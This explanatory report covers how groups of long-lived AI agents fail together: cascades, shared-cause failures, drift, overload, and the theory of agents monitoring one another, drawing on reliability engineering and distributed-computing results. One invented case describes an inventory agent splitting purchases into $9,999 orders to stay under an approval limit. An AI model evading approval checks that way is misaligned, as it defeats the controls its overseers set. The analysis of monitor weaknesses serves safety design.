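# Failure cascades and mutual monitoring in groups of long-lived AI agents

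## Long-lived agent groups and the ways they fail

A long-lived agent group is a set of AI agents that work together for days or weeks, usually on one project or in one business, and share some of their memory, tools and communication channels. Developers build such groups to get more work done faster, and they often expect the members to check one another. Groups can also fail in ways that a single agent cannot. A mistake can spread from one member to another, or several members can go wrong at once because they run on the same model. The agent assigned to catch these errors may have stopped doing so weeks earlier.

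### Agents and what they share

In this report, an agent is a running AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. The model is nearly always a large language model, which by itself only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The model plans a step, the surrounding software (the "harness") converts the plan into an action such as sending an email or running a program, and the model receives the outcome as input for its next step.

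A language model keeps no memory of its own between rounds. It works from a limited stretch of text called the context window, so when a task outlasts that window, the information it needs has to be stored elsewhere, such as in a notes file, a database, a summary of earlier work, or a handover document that one agent leaves for its successor. A long-lived agent is one that keeps state of this kind (memory, files, relationships) and acts for days or weeks without a reset. Much of that state is the agent's own earlier writing, so a mistake in it persists too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), warns that agents can lose earlier instructions or depart from their roles as the window fills, and that memory software can lose information when it condenses an agent's history.

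The members of a group usually share a model. An operator can start any number of instances from one specification, each with its own context. The best-known group of 2026 was the swarm that attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and the newsletter Understanding AI describes its agents as mostly clones. Members may also share instructions, memory, tools, and infrastructure, including the network, file system, passwords, and cloud provider. Two agents that edit the same file affect each other even if they never exchange a message, and Reid and colleagues count that as a link like any other.

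### Four agents in a warehouse

Suppose a wholesaler of tinned food has four AI agents run its warehouse. The stock agent keeps a table of what is on the shelves. The ordering agent reads that table and buys from suppliers. The payment agent pays invoices, and the checking agent reviews the others' work each night and sends the human manager a report. All four run on the same model, write to the same database and leave notes in the same folder.

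In a **cascade**, one agent's fault causes faults in others, which cause more. For example, a delivery of 40 cartons arrives with 12 tins in each, and the stock agent records 40 tins instead of 480. The ordering agent sees a shortage in the stock table and buys another 440 by express. The payment agent pays the invoice because it matches an order, which leaves too little cash for the haulier's bill. The haulier suspends collections, and customers' orders pile up at the loading door. The checking agent finds no problem because it compares the purchase with the same incorrect stock table. Only the stock agent misread anything, so correcting its entry in time would have prevented all the later errors.

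In a **common-cause failure**, several agents fail together because of something they share. The failure doesn't spread between them, so there is no path to interrupt. Suppose that in June a supplier delivers tins with the use-by date 05/11, meaning 5 November, and the model behind all four agents reads it in the American order as 11 May, which has already passed. The stock agent pulls the tins from the shelves, the ordering agent strikes the supplier off its list, and the payment agent refuses the invoice. The checking agent opens the delivery note itself, misreads the date the same way, and approves all three decisions. Correcting any one of the four agents would have left the other three wrong. The shared cause can also be as mundane as a database password, which stops all four agents in the same minute when it expires.

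The two can look alike from outside. Both produce **correlated failure**, in which agents fail together, for whatever reason, more often than they would if they failed independently. They need different repairs, but a log of only which agent failed and when is not enough to tell them apart. A check at the handover between the stock agent and the ordering agent could have caught the 40 tins, but it would not help with the date if it ran on the same model.

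**Redundancy**, which means having several agents do or check the same thing so that one fault does no harm, helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss one fault in ten, and miss them independently, a fault gets past both only one time in a hundred. If they miss the same faults, the second checker adds nothing. Real models fall between these extremes, depending on their **error correlation**, which is how much more often two models are wrong together, or wrong in the same way, than they would be by chance.

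A **coordination failure** is a bad joint result that occurs even though each agent does its own part as designed. The ordering agent's instructions are to never run out of stock, and the payment agent's are to hold on to cash for as long as the contracts allow. Before Christmas, the ordering agent doubles its purchases and the payment agent pays each invoice on the last permitted day. The suppliers, waiting for twice the money, move the company to the back of the queue. Deliveries slow down, so the ordering agent orders earlier and in larger quantities, which brings in more invoices. The two instructions together cause the problem, so there is no faulty agent to repair. Coordination failures can also occur when the agents' goals don't conflict. If the stock agent and the ordering agent are both allowed to call an emergency delivery, both will call one when stock runs short, and the company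 will get two.

A **silent failure** is a breakdown that raises no alarm because the failing part still appears to work. For example, suppose a software update moves new purchase orders to a different folder. The checking agent keeps reading the old folder, finds no problems there, and sends the manager a nightly report of no discrepancies for three weeks. If the agent had crashed, the missing report would have revealed the failure by morning.

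Cascades and coordination failures can also be silent, because the term describes how a failure looks, whatever its cause. Common-cause failures are especially likely to be silent. When the four agents misread the date, they agreed with one another, and an operator normally takes agreement as reassurance. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups built from one model, describes this pattern: "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

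Long runs also bring **drift**, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour or aims with no change to its model. Suppose the stock agent is first told to count every aisle every week. Its first handover note shortens this to "count aisles weekly", and a later one to "count aisles regularly". By autumn its successor counts an aisle only after an order has gone wrong, even though each note was a passable summary of the one before. Reid and colleagues describe a collective version in which agents adapt to one another until their shared vocabulary and records no longer match the facts, without an initial error or a specific decision that an investigator could identify as the cause.

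Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, encountered drift when it ran hundreds of agents on one codebase for weeks. Its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports real progress but says the agents still need "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". These fresh starts also discard some of the memory that made the agents long-lived.

### What agents can check about one another

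Mutual monitoring means that the agents in a group check one another's state, work or conduct. The easiest thing to check is whether a peer is alive. The payment agent can expect a signal from the stock agent every ten minutes and treat a gap as a sign of failure. A mechanism that one machine uses to detect another's failure in this way is called a failure detector, and computer scientists had worked out much of the theory long before language models existed. A failure detector would not have helped with the checking agent and its old folder, because that agent was running and would have answered every signal.

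To judge whether a peer's work is right, a monitor needs evidence that the peer did not supply. In the cascade, the checking agent compared the purchase with the stock table, which contained the error, but a photograph of the shelf would have revealed it.

It is even harder to tell whether a peer is still pursuing its assigned goal, because each action may be defensible on its own. The monitor needs the original instruction and a record of the peer's actions long enough to show where they are leading. Groups often have neither. Reid and colleagues list a "task verification gap" among the conditions that make failures more likely, meaning that agents check their own pieces but none compares the finished whole with what the user asked for.

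Monitoring also adds connections between agents, and faults can spread through them. If a checking agent wrongly concludes that the stock agent has stopped running and starts a replacement, two agents end up writing to the same table.

### How large the groups are

Groups of agents are now too large for human readers to follow, which is much of why developers want machines to do the checking. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest joint effort that a developer has documented in any detail. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents arrived at what the company presents as a solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, some 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during that work, or about 500 a minute. On a related problem, nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours. OpenAI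 also moved its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through, changing the one thing they all shared. A group can be long-lived even if its members are replaced, and it is unclear whether any single agent lasted the whole 88 hours.

Anthropic reports larger numbers, but for agents that share a platform rather than a joint task. About 30,000 were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a report on Anthropic's own disclosure. That figure is therefore a better guide to how many agents a common cause could reach than to the size of any team. An automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A slower review flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. All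 of this monitoring comes from outside the group, whereas Cursor built checking into the group by dividing its agents into planners, workers and "judges", according to Fortune (2026).

Only a few developers run groups on this scale so far. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 deliberate coordination between agents was rare, apart from coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks. When agents in the same company did interact, they did so through shared documents, calendars or code, so some organisations may have an agent group they didn't plan. The benefits of larger groups also look modest so far. Understanding AI reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5, that the largest gain came between one agent and ten, and that adding more mostly produced the same result sooner.

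### Other ways to sort the failures

The terms above classify failures by how the agents' faults are related. Other classifications, such as the one in the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, are based on mechanism. That report is useful because it illustrates each of its six failure modes with an invented business case. It covers groups in which one organisation controls every agent. Most of its modes fit the terms used here, though not one to one.

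| Failure mode (2025) | Invented case | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K; purchasing, production and shipping agents act on it | Cascade |
| Inter-agent communication failures | A grid agent reports a substation "stable", meaning out of danger; a publicity agent announces that power is back, and demand overloads it | Coordination failure |
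| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new scheme | Common-cause failure |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents falls in line with the first speaker's taste for social-media campaigns | Cascade, by way of agreement |
| Deficient theory of mind (a poor model of what peers know or will do) | One agent stocks up on games consoles for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% | Coordination failure |
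| Mixed motive dynamics | An inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 to stay under a cash-flow agent's $10,000 approval limit | Coordination failure |

The table has no separate row for silent failure because nearly every failure in it goes unnoticed for a while. It also omits drift, which the institute's 2026 report added. That report regrouped the other failures too, treating monoculture and conformity as background conditions that can each lead to a single failure called false consensus. The field has not settled on one list, and the 2025 report cites a coarser scheme by Hammond and colleagues that divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

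### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these failures comes from different kinds of work, each with its own main weakness. Theory gives exact results, but under assumptions that language-model agents often break, such as that failed machines simply stop or that failures have known probabilities. Researchers who measure model errors put the same questions to many models and count the wrong answers they share, so their samples are large but include only models taking tests, not agents at work. Researchers can also trace a mistake back through the logs of a failed run to see the path it took, although they may misjudge where it began. Planting a mistake lets them measure how far it spreads, but not how often such mistakes arise. Laboratory experiments allow clean comparisons, but mostly over short runs with nothing at stake. Reid and colleagues ask, for instance, whether an agent's greed in a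 stylised prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, predicts greed in a real negotiation over resources. Simulated societies run for longer, but in an invented world and usually only a few times. Observation of real use is realistic and sometimes covers a great deal of activity, as in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions. However, nobody controls what else changes in the meantime, and the developer often decides what to publish. Incident reports give the most detail about single cases, but they leave out most silent failures because somebody has to notice a failure before it can be reported.

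## The theory of shared causes and cascades

Most of the mathematics of groups that fail together is older than language models. Engineers developed it to study nuclear plants and flight computers, and sociologists and physicists developed it to study fads and power grids. It covers how much redundancy helps when the members share a weakness, and how far a fault spreads once one member has it.

### Voting with a shared weakness

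Suppose three agents read each delivery note in the warehouse and the majority reading counts. Each agent is wrong on 10% of notes. If they err independently, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%. The vote therefore fails on 2.8% of notes, a little over a quarter of a single agent's error rate.

Now suppose half of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects all three agents at once, such as the date format that the shared model misreads. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where β is the shared fraction of failures, here 0.5. The shared cause affects 5% of notes, and every agent gets those wrong. On the other 95%, the agents fail independently at some rate q. Each agent's total failure rate is still 10%, so 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10 and q ≈ 5.3%. A majority of the three agents then fails on 3q²(1 −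 q) + q³ ≈ 0.8% of those remaining notes, and the overall failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%.

| Agents voting | Vote fails, all failures independent | Vote fails, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Extra agents remove only the independent part. The shared 5% is a floor, and a thousand agents would still sit on it.

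*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to three language-model agents and adds the voter, the software that combines their answers, which the simple version of the model leaves out. If the voter fails on 1% of cases, the system fails on at least 1% of cases, whatever the agents do. The paper also shows that counting any two failed agents as a failed vote can be too pessimistic. Its agents return lists of codes, and the voter keeps a code if two of the three lists contain it. If one agent forgets the first code and another forgets the second, the vote still recovers both, because it loses a code only when two agents forget the same one.

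The paper mentions calling in a human reviewer whenever the agents disagree, but does not evaluate this remedy. In the warehouse example, the three agents disagree on about 14% of notes. A reviewer who read all of these and made no mistakes would reduce the failure rate only from 5.8% to 5.0%, because the agents agree on most of the notes the group gets wrong.

### Counting independent opinions

A common shorthand turns the correlation between agents into a head count. If r is the error correlation between any two of n agents, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the effective number of independent members is

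n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance, across tasks, of the share of agents that vote correctly. If n agents vote independently and each is right with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p)/n. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance for correlated agents, which is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between two agents' votes. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent agents whose share of correct votes would vary as much. At r = 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8 and a hundred to 1.98. The number can never exceed 1/r, so, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out, agents correlated at 0.5 never amount to more than two independent opinions, however many agents there are.

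The formula assumes that all the agents are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also describes variance, not the chance that the majority is wrong. In the beta-factor example, r is about 0.47, so a very large group counts as about two independent agents. Two independent agents that each err on 10% of tasks are both wrong on 1% of tasks, but the large group's vote is wrong on 5%.

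The value of r also does not determine how low the vote's failure rate can go. Take two groups in which every agent is wrong 10% of the time and r is one third. In the first, a quarter of the tasks are tricky. Each agent independently gets a tricky task wrong 40% of the time and never errs on the others. If the group is large, its majority vote is almost always right, because most agents get even the tricky tasks right. In the second group, the agents are all right or all wrong together on a third of the tasks, and they err independently on the rest. However large this group is, its vote fails at least 3.3% of the time, because all the agents are wrong on 10% of that third. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves the general result that, as a group grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of tasks on which an agent is more likely than not to fail, plus half the share on which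 its chances are even.

An operator who measures only pairwise correlation can therefore underestimate the floor. This may be the usual error with real models, since *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, about twice as many as it predicted from pairwise failures.

Mistakes about correlation can be large. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) derives a bound on the failure rate of correlated votes, which is ρp plus (1 − ρ) times the rate for independent votes, where ρ is the correlation and p is one agent's error rate. It then claims that eleven agents with p = 5% can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still fail only 3.4 times in a million. The bound does not support this claim, because at ρ = 0.99 the first term alone is 4.95%, almost the error rate of a single agent. The first term falls below 3.4 in a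 million only if ρ is below about 0.00007.

The same arithmetic applies when one agent checks another. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are correlated at 0.5, then 5.5% of faults get past both, compared with 1% if the reviewers were independent. *Who Audits Whom* translates this into the beta factors that safety engineers use. It calculates a β of up to 0.46 for a correlation it takes as typical of models from seven vendors. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, gives a range of 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable equipment. The comparison depends on one assumed error rate and one form of the model, but the gap is about ten times, so both could be somewhat wrong without closing it.

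Extra agents also cost money that could instead let a single agent think for longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares the two options for a hypothetical agent whose error rate falls from 16% towards a minimum of 8% as it gets more time. With a large budget, a vote among many quick copies beats the one slow agent only if the copies fail together less than 8% of the time. In the simplest version of the paper's model, this requires the correlation between the copies' failures to be below about 0.5.

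### Why separate versions fail on the same inputs

Agents may share causes of failure even if they were built separately rather than copied. Software engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail separately when they proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. In this technique, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Writing everything several times was expensive, so the technique stayed mostly in safety-critical systems. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reports that people have taken it up again now that language models write code cheaply.

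Redundant software was modeled on hardware, where redundancy works because parts wear out at different times. Programs fail because of design mistakes, not wear. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why such mistakes coincide even when the programmers work independently.

Their argument starts from a function θ(x), the proportion of all the programmers who might take the job whose program would fail on input x. Pick two programmers at random. On a given input their programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, that comes to

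average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second term is positive unless every input is equally hard, so when difficulty varies, programs written by independent people fail together more often than chance would predict. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each shows tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins on each toss. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

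The effect grows as the difficulty of the notes becomes more uneven. Suppose nine delivery notes in ten are easy, with a 5% chance of a misreading, and the tenth is smudged, with a 55% chance. An agent is still wrong on 10% of notes overall. Two agents are both wrong on 3.3% of notes, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three agents is wrong on 6.4% of notes, a vote of five on 6.0% and a vote of seven on 6.1%. Adding more agents raises the rate further towards 10%, because the majority is usually wrong on smudged notes and a bigger vote makes that more likely. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar turning point in one of their examples, where seven versions did better than any other number.

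Failures are much rarer in their main example, where each program in the population fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, it took seventeen. They had no data on how difficulty varies and chose their distributions by hand, so the numbers are illustrations. The inequality holds for any distribution, but only on average. A particular pair of programs may happen to fail on different inputs and do better than if their failures were independent.

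For copies of one AI model, θ(x) is the share of runs in which the model gets input x wrong. A fresh run with its own random choices is much like a new programmer from the same population, and the same inputs are hard for it.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested independence directly. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The programs decided from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and they sent questions about the specification by email so that no one could pass on hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the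 testing would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separately written and extensively tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, which is about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

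Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so local teaching does not explain the coinciding failures. About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one overlooked the case where three points lie on a line and the middle point is the vertex. Knight and Leveson blamed misunderstandings of geometry and numerical analysis rather than an unclear specification.

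They also acknowledged the experiment's limits. It covered one small problem, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their studies. They wrote that the result did not mean that N-version programming does not work.

The fullest account of the dispute that followed comes from one side, Knight and Leveson. Their *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the technique at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. The critics said that the experiment had used a casual classroom process with too little testing, on a problem too small to allow real variety. Avizienis conjectured that with proper discipline, most of the faults would have disappeared before the programs were accepted. His own group's experiment had found few identical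 faults.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults without testing whether failures coincide, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for variety than their own specification did. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no majority has also failed, and that a recount, output by output, gave identical results.

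The most useful part of the reply is its evidence from a third group, NASA, which later studied 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the study used a method close to the one the critics favoured, one of the critics took part, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. This answers the charge that sloppy procedure produced the original result, but it does not show how many coincident failures a stricter process would remove.

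Both studies also found that voting helped. In the first, three-program votes failed on average 4 times in 100,000, compared with 7 times in 10,000 for a single program, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed about once in a million. In the NASA study, the improvement was about 30 times. An engineer who assumed independence would have overstated the benefit of redundancy many times over.

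Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that tests cannot establish that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to observe it for longer than is feasible.

### How far an error travels

In the cases so far, no agent passes anything to another. The simplest way to calculate the size of a cascade is with a branching process, in which each agent that accepts an error passes it on to the agents that read its output. Mathematicians also use branching processes to model family trees and epidemics.

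Let each agent's output have k readers, and let each reader accept an error in it with probability a. One affected agent then affects R = k × a others on average. Those affect R² more, then R³, and so on. Counting the first agent, the average size of the cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), provided that R is below 1.

With 8 readers who each accept the error 10% of the time, R is 0.8 and the average cascade reaches five agents. If the readers are slightly less careful and accept it 15% of the time, R is 1.2 and the average size has no limit, because each generation is on average larger than the last. Growth then stops only when too few new agents remain to sustain it. In a group of 1,000 whose readers are spread at random, a cascade that does not die out early ends at around 310 agents.

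Outcomes vary widely around the average. At R = 0.8, about 43% of errors convince no reader, and a few long chains account for much of the average of five. Even at R = 1.2, about 65% of errors die out on their own. An operator can therefore see several errors die out in a group that is already above the threshold and wrongly conclude that the group corrects itself.

A check at each handover lowers R. If it catches 30% of the errors that a reader would have accepted, R falls from 1.2 to 0.84 and the average cascade shrinks to about six agents. In this model, any catch rate above 17% brings R below 1, so a check at the handovers can be enough even if it misses most errors.

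The calculation holds only if each check has an independent 30% chance of catching an error. If all the checks run on one model that detects 30% of the kinds of error and misses the rest, the detected kinds never spread, but the others pass every check. Their R stays at 1.2, so they grow as they would without any checks. This is the same beta-factor problem, so a developer cannot judge a check by its catch rate alone.

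Long life raises R in a way that short experiments don't capture, because agents keep reading a wrong entry in a shared notes file long after a wrong chat message would have scrolled out of view. If eight agents consult the file every day and each consultation has only a 1% chance of passing the error on, R grows by 0.08 a day and exceeds 1 on the thirteenth day. The average number of readers also understates the danger, because a coordinator that reads everyone's notes and writes the summary everyone reads is both the most likely agent to pick up an error and the best placed to spread it.

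The branching process also assumes that each reader is new, although in practice a few agents read the same file repeatedly. It assumes that the error stays the same as it spreads, although a handover may correct it or make it worse.

### When one source is not enough

An agent can pick up a wrong number from a single table, but it may not adopt an opinion, such as that a supplier is unreliable, until several peers have expressed it. The sociologist Duncan Watts published the standard model of this second case in 2002. In his model, each member of a network has a threshold and changes its state once at least that fraction of its neighbours has changed. With a threshold of 18%, an agent with five neighbours changes after one of them does, because one in five is 20%. An agent with six neighbours needs two to change first, because one in six is only about 17%.

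Watts found that a single changed member can tip a large network if the members that give in to one neighbour form a connected cluster running through the network. Once that cluster has changed, the more stubborn members see many changed neighbours and follow. Large cascades don't happen in sparse networks, because no path runs through them, or in very dense ones, because each member listens to so many others that one changed neighbour does not sway it. They happen at densities in between. Near the dense end of that range they are rare but reach almost every member, so an operator can learn little from a long record of stability.

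More links always make a branching cascade worse, but in Watts's model they can stop one. Which model fits depends on how the agents use what they read. Both can apply to the same group if agents accept a figure from one contact but adopt a judgement only after hearing it from several. Watts also found that a network is more vulnerable when its members' thresholds vary, because a few easily persuaded members are enough to start a cascade. A group that mixes AI models for variety may therefore include one that is easily persuaded.

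### Overload, and failures that outlast their cause

Failures can also spread through workload. Ten checking agents share the nightly review, each busy 85% of the time. When one stops, the other nine take over its files and are busy 94% of the time. When a second stops, the remaining eight would need to work at 106% of their capacity. If overloaded agents time out and drop their files, each failure adds to the load on the rest until all have failed. This can happen even though none of the eight had a fault and no wrong information passed between them. If each of the ten agents had been busy only 70% of the time, the group could have lost three and still handled the work.

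How work moves between agents after a failure matters as much as the total amount of work. If all of a failed agent's files go to one neighbour, that neighbour's load doubles, and it survives only if it was using less than half its capacity. The same pattern occurs in electricity networks, where the current from a broken line shifts to the remaining lines.

Overload can also keep itself going. Suppose a database can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 80. The agents that use it wait a minute for an answer, then retry up to twice. If the database goes down for ten minutes, every request fails and every agent retries, so 240 requests a minute arrive. When the database comes back, it has a long queue of requests whose senders have already given up. It answers those first, so newer requests time out and their senders retry, which keeps the database running at full capacity while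 very few agents get an answer in time.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in 2021, in which a trigger pushes the system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. The outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 had a phase of this kind. Repairing the original fault does not end the failure, because the loop no longer depends on it. The operator has to weaken the loop instead. Switching off retries brings the load back to the normal 80 requests a minute, which is within capacity. Cutting new requests to below 33 a minute also works, because the system can then handle three attempts at each. The system was already vulnerable before the trigger, although at 80% utilisation it would have looked efficient.

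Groups that keep memory may have a similar loop in their records. If someone corrects the stock table but three agents' handover notes still contain the old figure, one of those agents may write it back into the table.

### Safeguards and where they conflict

The remedy for shared causes is diversity, but by the Eckhardt–Lee argument, a second model helps only to the extent that it tends to fail on different inputs. Giving the checker different evidence, such as a photograph of the shelf, can do more than switching to another vendor's model, because a smudged delivery note is hard for every reader. The remedies for branching cascades are checks at handovers and isolation, which means having fewer readers per document and limiting how long unverified entries stay in shared memory. The remedy for overload is spare capacity.

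The remedy for a feedback loop is a circuit breaker, software that sits between an agent and a service it uses. After a set number of failed calls, it blocks further calls and immediately returns an error. After a pause it lets one trial call through, and if that succeeds it restores the connection. In the database example, it would hold back the retries while the queue drains. A circuit breaker reacts only to failures it can detect, such as timeouts. It would not stop the entry of 40 tins, because every call that carried it succeeded.

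These safeguards can conflict. Redundancy uses up spare capacity. If ten agents are 30% busy and the operator has three of them do every task, they become 90% busy, and losing one leaves no slack. Spare copies of one model help with overload but not with an expired shared password. Isolation contains errors but also blocks corrections, and in Watts's model it can remove the dissenting neighbours that would have kept an agent from adopting an error. Agents cut off from a shared table will keep their own copies, which diverge. Diversity causes handover errors when two models use a word such as "stable" differently.

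When the checking agent stops answering and the circuit breaker in front of it opens, the ordering agent can either wait or continue unchecked. If it waits, orders pile up, and the backlog can overload the group when the checker returns. If it continues, every order goes through, and the loss of the check may go unnoticed. The better option depends on how many bad orders the checker was catching and how long it is unavailable, so neither the branching model nor the overload model is enough to decide between them.

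## The theory of machines that monitor one another

When the checking agent stops responding, the other agents have to decide whether it has failed or is only slow. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, along with the harder case of machines that keep responding but give wrong answers.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a signal that a machine sends regularly to show it is running. The timeout is how long a peer waits for a heartbeat before treating the machine as failed.

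A timeout is reliable only if there is a known limit on how long a working machine can take to respond, and with language-model agents there often isn't one. A hard problem can occupy a model for an hour, the model's host may delay requests at busy times, and an agent may wait overnight for a human's approval. Suppose the stock agent sends a heartbeat after each step, the payment agent allows it 30 minutes, and one step in 500 takes longer than that. If the stock agent takes 100 steps a day, the payment agent wrongly declares it dead about once every five days. A six-hour timeout would prevent most of these mistakes, but a crash at 9 a.m. would go unnoticed until 3 p.m.

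Computer scientists call a system asynchronous if nothing limits how long its messages and computing steps can take. In such a system, no timeout is long enough to tell a dead machine from a slow one. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if even one machine might stop without warning, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the group will ever agree on a yes-or-no question. The proof starts from a state in which both answers are still possible. Whenever one message is about to settle the question, the network can delay it until other messages have led the group to another undecided state. The machines cannot wait for the late message, because its sender might be dead. Such delays can keep the group undecided forever, even if no machine ever fails.

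Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of agreement in practice, but a designer has to add, for example, an assumption about timing or a procedure that uses random choices and finishes with probability 1.

### Completeness and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), asked how good a failure detector has to be for a group of machines to reach agreement. They required completeness, meaning that the detector eventually suspects every crashed machine and keeps suspecting it, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects machines that are still running. Each is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that always suspects every machine is complete and one that suspects none is accurate.

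Both requirements come in stronger and weaker forms. Under strong completeness, every working machine eventually suspects the crashed one, while under weak completeness at least one does. Machines can turn the weak form into the strong one by sending one another their lists of suspects. Each machine adds the names it receives to its own list, and removes a machine's name when it gets a message from that machine.

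Accuracy is harder to achieve. Its strongest form forbids suspecting any machine before it crashes, which Chandra and Toueg considered difficult or impossible in many real systems. The weakest form requires only that, after some point, no working machine suspects one particular working machine, though the detector can keep making mistakes about all the others forever. Chandra and Toueg proved that this is enough for the machines to reach agreement, as long as more than half of them keep working. The machines take turns as coordinator, and a decision goes through once the turn reaches a machine that no working machine suspects.

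They also outlined a practical detector. Each machine regularly sends an "is alive" message to all the others. If a peer's message doesn't arrive before a timeout, the machine adds that peer to its list of suspects. If a message arrives later, the machine removes the peer from the list and lengthens that peer's timeout. In a truly asynchronous system, machines may never stop wrongly suspecting live peers, but in many real systems the timeout eventually becomes long enough to prevent these mistakes. An agent whose tasks grow longer over the months would keep causing its peers to lengthen its timeout, so they would take longer and longer to notice a real crash.

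Some jobs do not need a timeout. *Heartbeat* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 1997) describes a detector that only counts the heartbeats from each machine. A sender on an unreliable network can wait to repeat a message until its count of the receiver's heartbeats has risen, so it eventually stops sending to a dead machine without having to declare it dead.

If the detector in Chandra and Toueg's scheme fails completely, the group may never reach a decision, but its members will not reach different ones. Groups of AI agents don't have this protection unless someone builds it, so a wrongly suspected stock agent and its replacement can both write to the same table. Chandra and Toueg describe an older system, Isis, that avoided such conflicts by forcing any wrongly suspected machine to shut down, which made the suspicion true. In the warehouse, the operator could cancel the old agent's database password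 before starting its replacement, but a false alarm would then destroy a healthy agent and whatever it had not yet written down.

### The Byzantine generals

These results assume that a failed machine stops. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) allows it to do anything, including sending different messages to different peers. In the paper's story, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of them, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

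If one of three generals is a traitor and their messages are unsigned, the two loyal generals cannot be guaranteed to agree on a plan. In an example from Imperial College London lecture notes, the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying, because he would receive the same two messages either way.

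With four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, the loyal lieutenants can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, a loyal lieutenant still has two true versions, one from the commander and one from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same result.

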